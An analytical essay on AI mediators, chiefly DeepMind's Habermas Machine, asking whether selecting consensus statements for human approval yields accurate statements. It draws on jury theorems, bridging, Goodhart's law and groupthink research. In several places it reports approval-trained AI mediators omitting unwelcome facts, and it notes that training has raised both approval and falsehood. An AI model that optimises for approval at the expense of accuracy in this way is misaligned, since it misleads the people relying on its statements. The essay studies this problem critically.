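# When agreement and truth come apart in machine-mediated deliberation

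## How AI mediators are rewarded for agreement

An AI mediator is a system that reads the views of a group and writes statements meant to win the group's approval. Its output is called a consensus statement and is offered as the common position of people who may have started out divided. Researchers build these systems from large language models and have tried them on questions like whether Britain should lower the voting age or renationalise its railways. Designers use people's approval both to train the system and to choose among its drafts. But people can approve of a text that is not accurate. A text is accurate, in the sense used here, if its factual claims are true and it includes the facts that matter to the question.

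*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes an example picked at random from questions on which a group disagreed. Three people in the UK answered the question "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" One wanted some limits in built-up areas lowered and better enforced to prevent accidents, but the higher limits left alone. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, saves little time and kills people. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model wrote a consensus statement saying that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near pedestrians should be stricter, and that drivers should be taught the effects of speeding, with fuel efficiency and pollution as the only examples. The statement doesn't mention accidents or deaths, although two of the three people had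 raised them and the number of lives at stake is probably the decisive fact for anyone setting a speed limit. Both sides might still have accepted it, since one keeps the limits and the other gets its environmental reasons, but the paper gives no ratings for this statement, so this is a guess.

### Facts, values and policy questions

Evidence can support or refute a factual claim, such as that lower speed limits reduce road deaths, but no measurement will settle a value judgement, such as that a person's home is private and the government has no business in it. This holds whatever philosophers conclude about moral truth, so it would be unfair to mark a mediator down for getting a value judgement "wrong". Most of the questions that researchers have put to AI mediators are policy questions, which involve both facts and values. Whether to lower the speed limit depends on how many deaths and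 how much delay would follow, and also on how much delay is acceptable to save a life. Truth is a fair standard only for the factual part, so two accurate statements can recommend opposite policies.

A consensus statement also makes a factual claim about the group. "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" is a claim about what the group thinks, and it can be wrong even if everything else in the text is correct. Designers of AI mediators have mostly worked on making statements faithful to the group, which is separate from making them accurate about the world. Bakker and colleagues wrote that a good summary rests on accurate information about the world, whereas a consensus rests on the opinions of the particular people who seek it. They chose questions on which reasonable, well-informed people might disagree, and threw out any with false presuppositions. Relying on participants'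 opinions works well for the value part of a policy question but less well for the factual part, because what three people think about road deaths is not evidence of the facts.

A statement can lose accuracy in three ways, and the outputs that Bakker and colleagues printed illustrate all of them.

When asked whether the government should subsidise house prices, a small version of the model wrote that subsidies would reduce the number of empty properties in the UK. None of the five participants had made that claim. It may be true, but no step in the system would have caught it if it were false.

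Omission is leaving out relevant facts, as in the speed limit case. On a question about banning smoking in the home, the main model wrote that the home is a private space and smoking there should stay legal. Two of the three opponents of a ban had singled out children for protection, but the statement did not mention children. Two participants strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the one supporter of a ban somewhat disagreed. A version of the model without the final step that selects for predicted approval proposed a ban where children are present, to protect them from passive smoking. All four participants rated that statement lower. This is only suggestive, because the second statement also proposed a different policy, so the lower ratings could reflect dislike of the ban, indifference to the risk to children, or both.

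Vagueness is saying too little for anyone to check. One of the weaker models in the same comparison offered the view that the government should subsidise house prices in so far as this is "seen to be in the national interest". Nobody could fact-check that sentence, and it would pass any test that only counts false claims. (Nor can the approval reward take the blame for it, because this model had only a prompt with examples and no selection step.)

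### Inside the Habermas Machine

The best-documented AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. A team mostly at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), published in *Science*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. They modelled it on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. The participants never talk to each other.

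A round takes about 15 minutes and usually involves five people. Each person first spends up to five minutes writing an opinion in private, and these opinions average 65 words. In the 2022 version, the instructions asked participants not to look anything up and the software blocked pasting, so the opinions drew on what people already knew or believed.

A generative model, a version of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, then takes in all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. A second and much smaller model does the judging. This is a personal reward model: it takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and returns a number for how much that member is likely to agree. The team trained it on pairs of statements that real participants had ranked, using what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model. If statements A and B have scores a and b, the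 predicted chance that the person prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

so equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Scoring all 16 candidates for each member yields a predicted ranking per person, in effect a ballot that the member never filled in.

The system counts these ballots by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. For each pair of candidates, it counts how many members rank one above the other. A candidate that wins all its comparisons wins the election. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The team wanted a rule under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote, a concern when one model has written all of them. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* also cites resistance to strategic voting, a reason given in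 the paper's supplement.

Human participants then rate and rank several winning statements from repeated runs, and a real election under the same rule picks one. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements through the same process of drafting and simulated voting. Participants hold a second real vote on the revised statements, then choose between the initial and revised winners.

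The critique stage can improve accuracy because a member who notices a missing fact can ask for it to be added. But this only works for facts that someone in the group already knows and thinks worth raising.

All the training data came from people's reactions to statements. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the generative model on group statements that participants had rated as high quality. These data came from 2,473 participants in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions. The reward model learned from the rankings, with quality ratings as a secondary signal. The 2022 instructions defined a high-quality statement as one that was clear and coherent and justified its position. Nobody labelled statements as true or false, so the training of either model did not directly favour true claims over false ones that people liked equally well.

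### Averaging approval or protecting the least satisfied

The 2022 predecessor had much the same design but counted votes differently. Bakker and colleagues took each member's predicted agreement as a number, u, and combined the numbers in a group of n people with a formula from welfare economics:

W = [ (1/n) × Σ u^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how heavily W penalizes inequality. When α is zero, W is the plain average of the members' scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose three people would give one statement agreement scores of 6, 6 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4. The first statement ranks higher when α is zero because its average is higher, but the second ranks higher when α is large enough because its lowest score is higher.

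In the experiment by Bakker and colleagues, statements selected under the different rules showed no reliable difference in either average or minimum agreement. In the one comparison that stood out from chance, the averaging rule did better for the least satisfied member, the reverse of the prediction. Bakker and colleagues suggest that averaging already raises dissenters' agreement, so the rules end up choosing similar texts. That seems plausible for groups of four or five people drawn from one crowdsourcing platform, but the result is weak evidence about groups with deeper divisions.

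In another test, they sometimes left a participant's opinion out of the input without telling anyone. The excluded participants agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. Agreement in this setting therefore depends partly on whether people find their own view in the text.

The Habermas Machine replaced the numerical scores with rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. The paper also credits the simulated election, which selects statements for predicted approval, more than any other part of the system with producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

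### What the trials measured

The trials, with 5,734 participants in all, measured whether people liked the statements and whether their views moved closer together. The main comparison was between the machine and human mediators. Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with instructions and a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time and endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length.

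A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The raters were judging how informative a statement seemed, and a confident false claim can seem as informative as a true one.

To measure division within groups, the team compared people's stances before and after. Their index is the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points and an even split scores zero. In three main cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, the index rose by about eight points on average. In the first cohort, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A further 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without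 mediation, and their groups did not converge. Something about the mediated statement therefore moved people, but it may not have been the AI, because groups converged similarly in an exploratory analysis of rounds where the human mediator had won.

The largest test in a realistic setting was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. On some questions, many separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The team found no significant link between these shifts and slant in the machine's statements.

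The trials could not show whether people ended up better informed. The assembly skipped the fact-finding and expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include, and the main measures in all of the trials were endorsement, quality ratings, preference and change of stance, none of which tests whether a statement is accurate. Participants often reported having learned about the issue, but that is their own impression. Bakker and colleagues came closest to an accuracy test in this line of work, reporting that a manual review found their model's statements "broadly accurate". They published no figure for this, and warned in the same passage that the model could produce misleading or false statements.

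### What the designers set aside

Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in the *Science* paper that the machine does no fact-checking, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They pointed out that other democratic processes share this weakness. Those processes, however, often have safeguards such as expert witnesses. In the 2026 paper, they wrote more bluntly that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the question of whether a discussion rests on trustworthy information, and prioritized aggregating opinions fairly over evaluating their substance. They now discuss adding factual support for participants.

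They also warned that simply extending the method to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance. This is probably because any specific claim may draw an objection, and objections become likelier as more people have to approve, while leaving a claim out loses approval only if somebody wanted it included. The small-group trials did not show this problem, since the machine wrote more than the humans did and raters found its statements more informative, but those groups had only five members. With a thousand opinions, it is hard even to verify that a statement reflects views that people really submitted.

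One proposed remedy is to work in layers, starting with 100 virtual tables of ten residents each, then moving to clusters of tables, and finally to a single statement for all 1,000. People could inspect the text at each level. But a fact known at only one table would have to survive three rounds of selection based on approval, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

Palomo Hernández argued in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the design overemphasises the desirability of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a related objection to Volpe, that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. In a letter to *Science*, the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a concern more closely related to accuracy. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science* (2025), participants may trust the machine because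 they think it is objective, and that trust may rest on a misunderstanding of how it works. If so, some of the approval in the trials was due to the machine's supposed neutrality rather than the content of the text.

The designers answer the first kind of criticism by saying that "common ground" means less than shared belief. They use the term for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and a statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. This is a reasonable defence of the machine as an aid to discussion. It also means that signing one of its statements is weak evidence that the signer believes its factual claims, and even weaker evidence that they are true.

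### Approval across groups

The Habermas Machine seeks approval from the group as a whole. Under the Schulze method, a statement wins if three of five members rank it first, whatever the other two think. The voting rule therefore does not require the winning statement to reflect minority views, but in practice minorities did influence the statements. They made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and in an analysis of the texts, their influence on the first statements equaled that share and rose to 36% after the critiques.

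Other systems do require agreement across groups. They use bridging, which ranks or selects content by its approval among people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose a town has 80 drivers and 20 cyclists who seldom like the same proposals. If one statement pleases 75 drivers and no cyclists, and another pleases 45 drivers and 12 cyclists, the first wins an ordinary vote but the second wins under bridging. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, chooses which notes to display in roughly this way.

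Bridging should help accuracy because people in one camp are less likely to approve a falsehood that the other camp favours. This protection fails when the opposed groups share an error. If drivers and cyclists both believe that a dangerous junction is safe, both will approve a statement that calls it safe, and their agreement will not reveal the mistake.

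## When approval from opposed groups tracks truth in theory

Agreement between people who usually disagree is good evidence for a claim if they would have been unlikely to agree had the claim been false. How unlikely that is depends on where their mistakes come from. Mathematicians have studied this for majority votes since the eighteenth century, and much of what they found also applies to cross-group approval.

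### Condorcet's theorem and correlated errors

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, where one answer is correct. Suppose that each member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

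If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 43.2%. A majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Independence is the weakest assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes will still correlate if they have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of framing the problem. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials didn't talk to each other, but many had presumably followed the same news, and all the members of a group read the same drafts. Raters' verdicts also correlate when raters gain by matching one another.

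Suppose 101 voters rely on the same evidence, which is sound three times out of four. When it is sound, each voter is right 70% of the time, and when it is misleading, each is right 30% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if the voters judged independently with the same accuracy. Adding voters won't help, because a large group can do no better than the evidence its members share. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem along these lines, showing that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

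The same arithmetic applies to two opposed camps. Suppose each camp reaches the right answer 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56.25% of cases and both are wrong in 6.25%, so when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If they rely on identical evidence and always reach the same answer, their agreement is still right only 75% of the time. If they never make the same mistake, their agreement is always correct. Bridging relies on political opponents rarely making the same mistake, and it fails when they do, for example when both camps learned the same outdated statistic at school.

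So it matters what kind of diversity a group has. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Several types of study support it, but tobacco companies funded them all. A panel balanced between left and right would not fix this, since the bias comes from the funding. Miller also discusses the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's view that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and no subgroup shares an ideology, interest or other trait that would explain its members' agreement. Miller replies that so many things influence people's views on so many issues that opposed groups will sometimes agree by accident. For example, the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and Miller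 argues that this agreement lends their view no support.

### What philosophers have claimed for consensus

In the early 1970s Habermas held something close to the view that truth is a kind of consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes an essay in which the truth condition of a proposition is "the potential assent of all others". Habermas meant assent under ideal conditions, but he soon saw that even a claim justified as well as anyone could wish can be false. He later held that the objective world makes a factual claim true. Rorty (2003), reviewing Habermas's book *Truth and Justification*, quotes it as insisting on "a justification-transcendent standard". Habermas still defines the validity of moral norms by what everyone affected could accept in a sufficiently reasonable discussion, so on this theory agreement is a much better basis for settling the value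 part of a policy question than the factual part.

In Habermas's view, agreement can still be evidence about facts if it results from the right kind of argument. Participants have to presume that nobody with a relevant contribution is excluded, that all have an equal voice, that they speak honestly and without self-deception, and that nobody is coerced. Real discussions seldom meet these conditions, and nobody can certify that one has. A factual claim is also, in principle, addressed to everyone. Cormick's *Habermas, Rorty y el problema de los interlocutores competentes* quotes the requirement that a speaker be able to defend the claim with good reasons "at any time and against anybody", which five people talking for 15 minutes would struggle to meet.

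In *Political Communication in Media Society* (2006), Habermas called it an empirical question whether deliberation makes political decisions better informed. He cited experiments by the political scientist Michael Neblo in which groups debated issues such as affirmative action. Members became better informed, and their opinions shifted in one direction rather than polarising. Habermas thought such small studies lend only limited support to claims about whole societies. The experiments also involved people who answered one another's arguments, which participants in the Habermas Machine trials could not do.

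Two other philosophers defend democracy partly on the grounds that it tends to produce good decisions. Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), argues that a large and varied group can out-think a small group of able people because its members approach problems differently. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but rejects rule by the competent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, no one can identify the more competent beyond reasonable doubt, and those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. For Estlund, a democratic decision has authority because the procedure that produced it is acceptable and does better than chance. The losing side therefore has a reason to comply but needn't conclude that it was mistaken.

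Both are claims about how a procedure performs over many decisions, so they give little reason to believe any particular text that a group has approved. Landemore also mentions settings where nobody ever learns for certain whether a decision was correct, which would make a procedure's record hard to check. Accuracy here concerns only the factual part of a policy question, which weakens the objection from some critics who doubt that political questions have correct answers.

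Nicholas Rescher was more sceptical of consensus than any of them. Marsonet, in *Pragmatism and Political Pluralism*, quotes Rescher's view that truth and consensus converge "only in the ideal limit", where ideally rational people inquire under ideal conditions. People with different experience will reasonably reach different conclusions, so neither agreement nor disagreement from others shows whether a view is right. Rescher (1995), in *Is Consensus Required for a Benign Social Order?*, argued that insisting on general consensus in public affairs is unrealistic and counter-productive, because it removes the stimulus of competition and rivalry. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, pointed out that the history of science has many examples of progress without consensus.

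These arguments count against demanding agreement, but they don't show that agreement reached without pressure is worthless as evidence. They do suggest that mediation could do harm that a single round would not reveal, because a dissenter who accepts a well-written compromise may also stop looking for the evidence that would have proved the others wrong.

### Why the midpoint has no special claim to truth

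A middle position can be a fair compromise when values conflict, but it is a poor guide to facts. Designers still sometimes treat agreement as finding the middle. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) lists several ways to select a consensus statement, and one is to prompt a language model to pick the statement that best represents a "reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives".

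Suppose the drivers in a town believe a junction has two serious collisions a year and the cyclists believe it has twelve. The midpoint is seven. If police records show twelve, the cyclists are right and the midpoint is off by five. The midpoint is exactly right only if the two groups err by equal amounts in opposite directions. It also moves when people change their claims for reasons unrelated to the junction. If the cyclists start saying twenty without any new collisions being recorded, the midpoint rises to eleven.

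There is a case for splitting the difference when nobody can tell which camp is better informed. The midpoint's error is never larger than the average of the two camps' errors, so on average it does at least as well as picking a camp at random. This argument no longer holds once someone can look up the records. Many factual questions also have no midpoint. The council either has the legal power to close the junction or it does not, and a statement that it "may have some powers in this area" is only vague.

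### A model of selection with two groups

A simple model helps to separate what cross-group approval can correct from what it can't. Suppose that drivers and cyclists each rate a set of draft statements, and that their approval of a draft is

drivers: t + c + b

cyclists: t + c − b

Here t is the draft's accuracy, measured by the approval that accuracy earns. The term c is any other appeal the draft has for both groups, which might come from clear prose, flattery, a mistake both groups already believe, or wording too vague for anyone to object to. The term b is slant, which pleases one group as much as it annoys the other.

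Averaging the two groups' approval gives t + c, which removes the slant but keeps the shared appeal. An ordinary headcount in a town of 80 drivers and 20 cyclists would give t + c + 0.6b, so it would still reward slant towards the drivers.

Now let a system write n drafts and choose the one with the highest average approval, M = t + c. Assume that t and c follow a joint normal distribution across drafts. The winner's approval will then exceed the average draft's by m(n) × sd(M), where sd is the standard deviation and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 0.56 for two drafts, 1.77 for the 16 that the Habermas Machine writes, and 2.07 for 32. To find what this does to accuracy, note that each extra unit of M goes with an expected cov(t, M) / var(M) extra units of t. Since M = t + c, the covariance of t and M equals var t + cov(t, c). Multiplying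 the winner's lead in approval by this rate gives

expected change in accuracy = m(n) × (var t + cov(t, c)) / sd(t + c)

compared with a draft taken at random.

If there are 32 drafts and accuracy, t, has a standard deviation of 1, choosing directly on accuracy would gain 2.07. If shared appeal, c, also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with accuracy, then sd(t + c) is √2 and choosing by approval gains 2.07 / √2, or 1.46. That is about 70% of the gain from an expert who could see accuracy directly.

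Next, suppose that the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of accuracy and that their correlation is −0.75, because accurate drafts tend to contain facts that neither camp wants to hear. The covariance is −0.75 × 1 × 2 = −1.5, so the numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The variance of t + c is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. The change in accuracy is 2.07 × (−0.5) / √2 = −0.73, so the winning draft is less accurate on average than one picked at random.

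| How the system chooses among 32 drafts | sd of c | Correlation of t and c | Expected change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy itself | any | any | +2.07 |
| By average approval | 1 | 0 | +1.46 |
| By average approval | 1 | −0.75 | +0.73 |
| By average approval | 2 | 0 | +0.93 |
| By average approval | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| By average approval | 2 | −0.75 | −0.73 |

Selection lowers accuracy only when unwelcome truths are common enough that cov(t, c) falls below −var t. Equivalently, the correlation must be below −sd(t) / sd(c), which is impossible unless appeal varies more than accuracy does. The condition is more plausible for questions where both camps dislike the answer, for example if making the junction safe would slow the traffic, take away a cycle lane and raise everyone's council tax. Writing more drafts makes the gain or loss in accuracy larger but does not change its sign.

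In the uncorrelated case, averaging approval across the two groups gives a gain of 1.46, however strong the slant is. If the system chose by the drivers' approval alone, and slant were independent of the other terms, the gain would fall to 1.20 with a slant standard deviation of 1 and to 0.62 with a standard deviation of 3. Cross-group approval therefore helps accuracy most where the camps are furthest apart.

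### Scoring by the less approving group

Many bridging systems don't average. They score a statement by the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes this "max-min agreement" as perhaps the simplest version of bridging, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the same rule to represent bridging in a comparison of methods. In the model, the lower of t + c + b and t + c − b is

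t + c − |b|

so the rule penalises slant in either direction. Suppose that an accurate statement about the junction has t = 2, c = 0 and b = −2.5, because cyclists welcome it and drivers resent it. It scores −0.5. A bland statement with t = 0, c = 0.5 and b = 0 scores 0.5 and wins, whereas averaging would have preferred the accurate one by 2 to 0.5. The rule drops truths that only one side accepts.

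It also drops falsehoods that only one side accepts, which is the reason for using it. If divisive statements tend to be less accurate than others, the penalty on |b| removes more error than truth. If one camp is right about a question and the other rejects the evidence, the penalty reduces accuracy. The system cannot determine from the votes which situation applies. Community Notes instead estimates each note's slant from the pattern of votes and separates it from the note's general appeal. That brings its score closer to t + c, but it cannot separate t from c either.

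### Goodhart's law applied to approval

The problem with c is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Approval may be a decent measure of accuracy among statements that people wrote for other reasons, but a worse one among statements chosen because people approve of them.

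El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure that equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. Average approval has the same form, with accuracy as the goal and shared appeal as the discrepancy. Their main results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest-scoring candidates falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the correlation can become negative. Beyond some point, stricter selection then loses some of the accuracy that milder selection had gained.

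The model assumes normality, but a few drafts might have extraordinary appeal, perhaps because they hit on a slogan that everyone loves, and would win whatever their accuracy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed discrepancies is that if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of candidates can be counter-productive. Taking the best of 32 means selecting the top 3%. Nobody seems to have measured whether the appeal of consensus statements has a heavy tail, so it's unclear how far this applies to AI mediators.

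A lower correlation among the top candidates does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption of independence, makes the same distinction and recommends looking at the expected value of the goal. By its definitions, the case that gained 1.46 shows no Goodhart effect, since expected accuracy keeps rising with the approval threshold. The case that lost 0.73 shows a "strong" effect, since expected accuracy keeps falling as the threshold rises.

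Additivity is a more doubtful assumption than normality. The model counts accuracy fully in both groups' approval, but people can't reward accuracy they don't notice. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1, and each unit raises approval by only a quarter of a point. Selection then lowers accuracy once the covariance between accuracy and appeal falls below −0.25, rather than −1. Appeal no longer has to vary more than accuracy, and a mild tendency for true statements to be unwelcome is enough. Accuracy probably goes largely unnoticed on many technical questions, where neither group could spot an error in a confident paragraph.

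The model also holds the set of drafts fixed, whereas training changes what the system writes. Suppose a sentence about the cost of the junction adds 1 to accuracy and takes 2 from shared appeal, so leaving it out raises approval by 1 in both groups. Selection can reward the omission only if some draft already omits the sentence. A system trained on approval can learn to omit such sentences every time, and then none of its 32 drafts will mention the cost. Average accuracy will have fallen before selection begins, and no later voting rule can restore it.

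*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar problem as "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal used to go together. The paper contrasts this with the milder "regressional" form, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone and gets less skill than it hoped. An approval score that gains 1.46 when 2.07 was possible is an example of the regressional form, and a designer can allow for it by expecting less of the winner. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary statements contain little sign of it.

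Training need not have this effect. If accuracy were the easiest way to win approval from both groups, training would raise t. Whether it does is an empirical question, and in some experiments on language models, training raised both approval and falsehood. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a further problem that would arise even without training. In their simplified simulation, a recommendation algorithm changes its user's preferences, and a strong Goodhart effect follows. Similarly, a town that used a mediator year after year might come to prefer the kind of statement the mediator produces, and a test on a fixed set of opinions would not detect the change.

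## Groupthink, unshared information and social influence in human groups

The example of the drivers and cyclists took each camp's approval as given. In real groups, people form their views partly by listening to one another, and psychologists have studied for decades how this affects the quality of decisions. In many of their experiments, they could check whether an answer was right or wrong, which was not possible in the trials of the Habermas Machine.

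### Janis's theory of groupthink

In April 1961, an American-backed force of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and lost within three days. President Kennedy had approved the invasion after meetings with some of the ablest people in the American government. For *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis went through hundreds of documents on this decision and three other failures: the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the escalations of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically, and called this "groupthink".

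Janis's book *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) made the theory famous. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists the four causes he proposed in it: a cohesive group, insulation from outsiders, a leader who isn't impartial, and no methodical procedure for making decisions. Janis considered cohesion the most important, and later added stress, low self-esteem and a shared ideology.

Janis also described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for consent, and some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, wrote a memorandum strongly objecting to the invasion but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert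 Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and said that the President's mind was made up. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, never told the group that three officials outside it had strong objections.

The group's members also wrongly believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Cuba's air force before the landing. According to Janis, none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about this, so their agreement was no further evidence for the CIA's estimate.

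For comparison, Janis studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The group that handled the missile crisis was largely the one that had planned the Bay of Pigs invasion, but Kennedy had changed how it worked. Janis's remedies include a leader who withholds their preference, outside experts who challenge the group, a devil's advocate at every meeting, and a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts. An AI mediator that collects opinions and critiques in private lets people raise doubts without voicing them in front of the leader, which Kennedy's meetings did not.

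### Which parts of the theory found support

Janis chose which failures to study knowing how they had turned out, and almost any discussion looks flawed once it has ended in disaster. According to an article in The Psychologist, Janis apparently thought experiments were sterile and artificial, so other researchers had to run the stricter tests.

Tetlock and four colleagues (1992) carried out the most ambitious historical test in Esser's review. They studied ten decisions, including seven that Janis had analysed, using books and articles about each. They recorded how those accounts portrayed each group, using a standard set of descriptions of group behaviour, and compared the results with the profiles of ideal groupthink and ideal careful decision-making. The comparison confirmed Janis's classification of all seven. It also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink,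 but not President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, so a group can apparently fail badly without groupthink.

Their statistical model of the causes supported only part of the theory. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, but cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to it. Ten cases are few for a model of this kind, and the people who wrote the source books knew the outcomes, as Janis did.

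The 11 laboratory studies that Esser reviewed gave similar results. Experimenters made groups more cohesive by, for example, bringing friends together or telling strangers that their personalities matched. In three of the studies, members of the cohesive groups censored themselves less, the opposite of what Janis predicted. A meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Some critics argue that these manipulations were too weak to make people feel like a group.

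Leadership had more consistent effects. In an experiment by Flowers (1977), groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. In one by Leana (1985), groups tended to go along with a directive leader who stated a preference early, although their members privately agreed with the group's solution less than members of other groups did. Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups required to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. An AI mediator has no stake in the outcome, but it does show people a finished text early on. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials wrote down their own opinions first, which should have weakened any influence the early text had.

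McCauley (1989) reanalysed the historical cases of groupthink. In two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members agreed in public without being convinced. In four others, they had come to believe what the group believed. A secret ballot can expose the first kind of agreement but not the second, because members who sincerely hold a mistaken view will vote for it.

Robert Baron, in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), argued that Janis correctly identified the symptoms of groupthink but not its causes. According to Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011), Baron concluded that groupthink occurs in far more settings than Janis envisioned. If so, a lack of loyalty to one another isn't enough to protect five strangers on a crowdsourcing platform from it. But if most groups show the symptoms, the theory no longer explains why some groups make terrible decisions and others don't.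 Rose also notes that researchers have adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups can also go wrong without anyone feeling pressure to conform, because of how facts are spread among their members. In a hidden profile task, members can identify the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain the idea with 11 equally convincing facts, seven for option A and four for option B. Suppose three councillors must choose between a roundabout at the dangerous junction (A) and a set of traffic lights (B).

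| | Facts for the roundabout | Facts for the lights | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | Lights |
| Councillor Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | Lights |
| Councillor Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | Lights |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | Roundabout |

Nobody in this group believes anything false, and all three would sincerely approve of a statement recommending the lights, but the statement would be less accurate because of what it leaves out. More sophisticated vote-counting won't help either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example in which three people judge a suspect and still reach the wrong verdict when confident votes get more weight.

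Discussion could reveal the six facts known to only one councillor each, but Stasser and Titus predicted that it usually won't. More people can mention a fact that everyone knows, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Suppose each councillor mentions each fact they know with a probability of 0.4. A fact that all three know then has a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. On average the group hears 3.2 facts for the roundabout and 3.1 for the lights, so the roundabout's seven-to-four lead almost disappears. If the councillors are also only half as likely to mention a fact against their own preference, the group hears about 1.7 facts for the roundabout, and the lights win easily.

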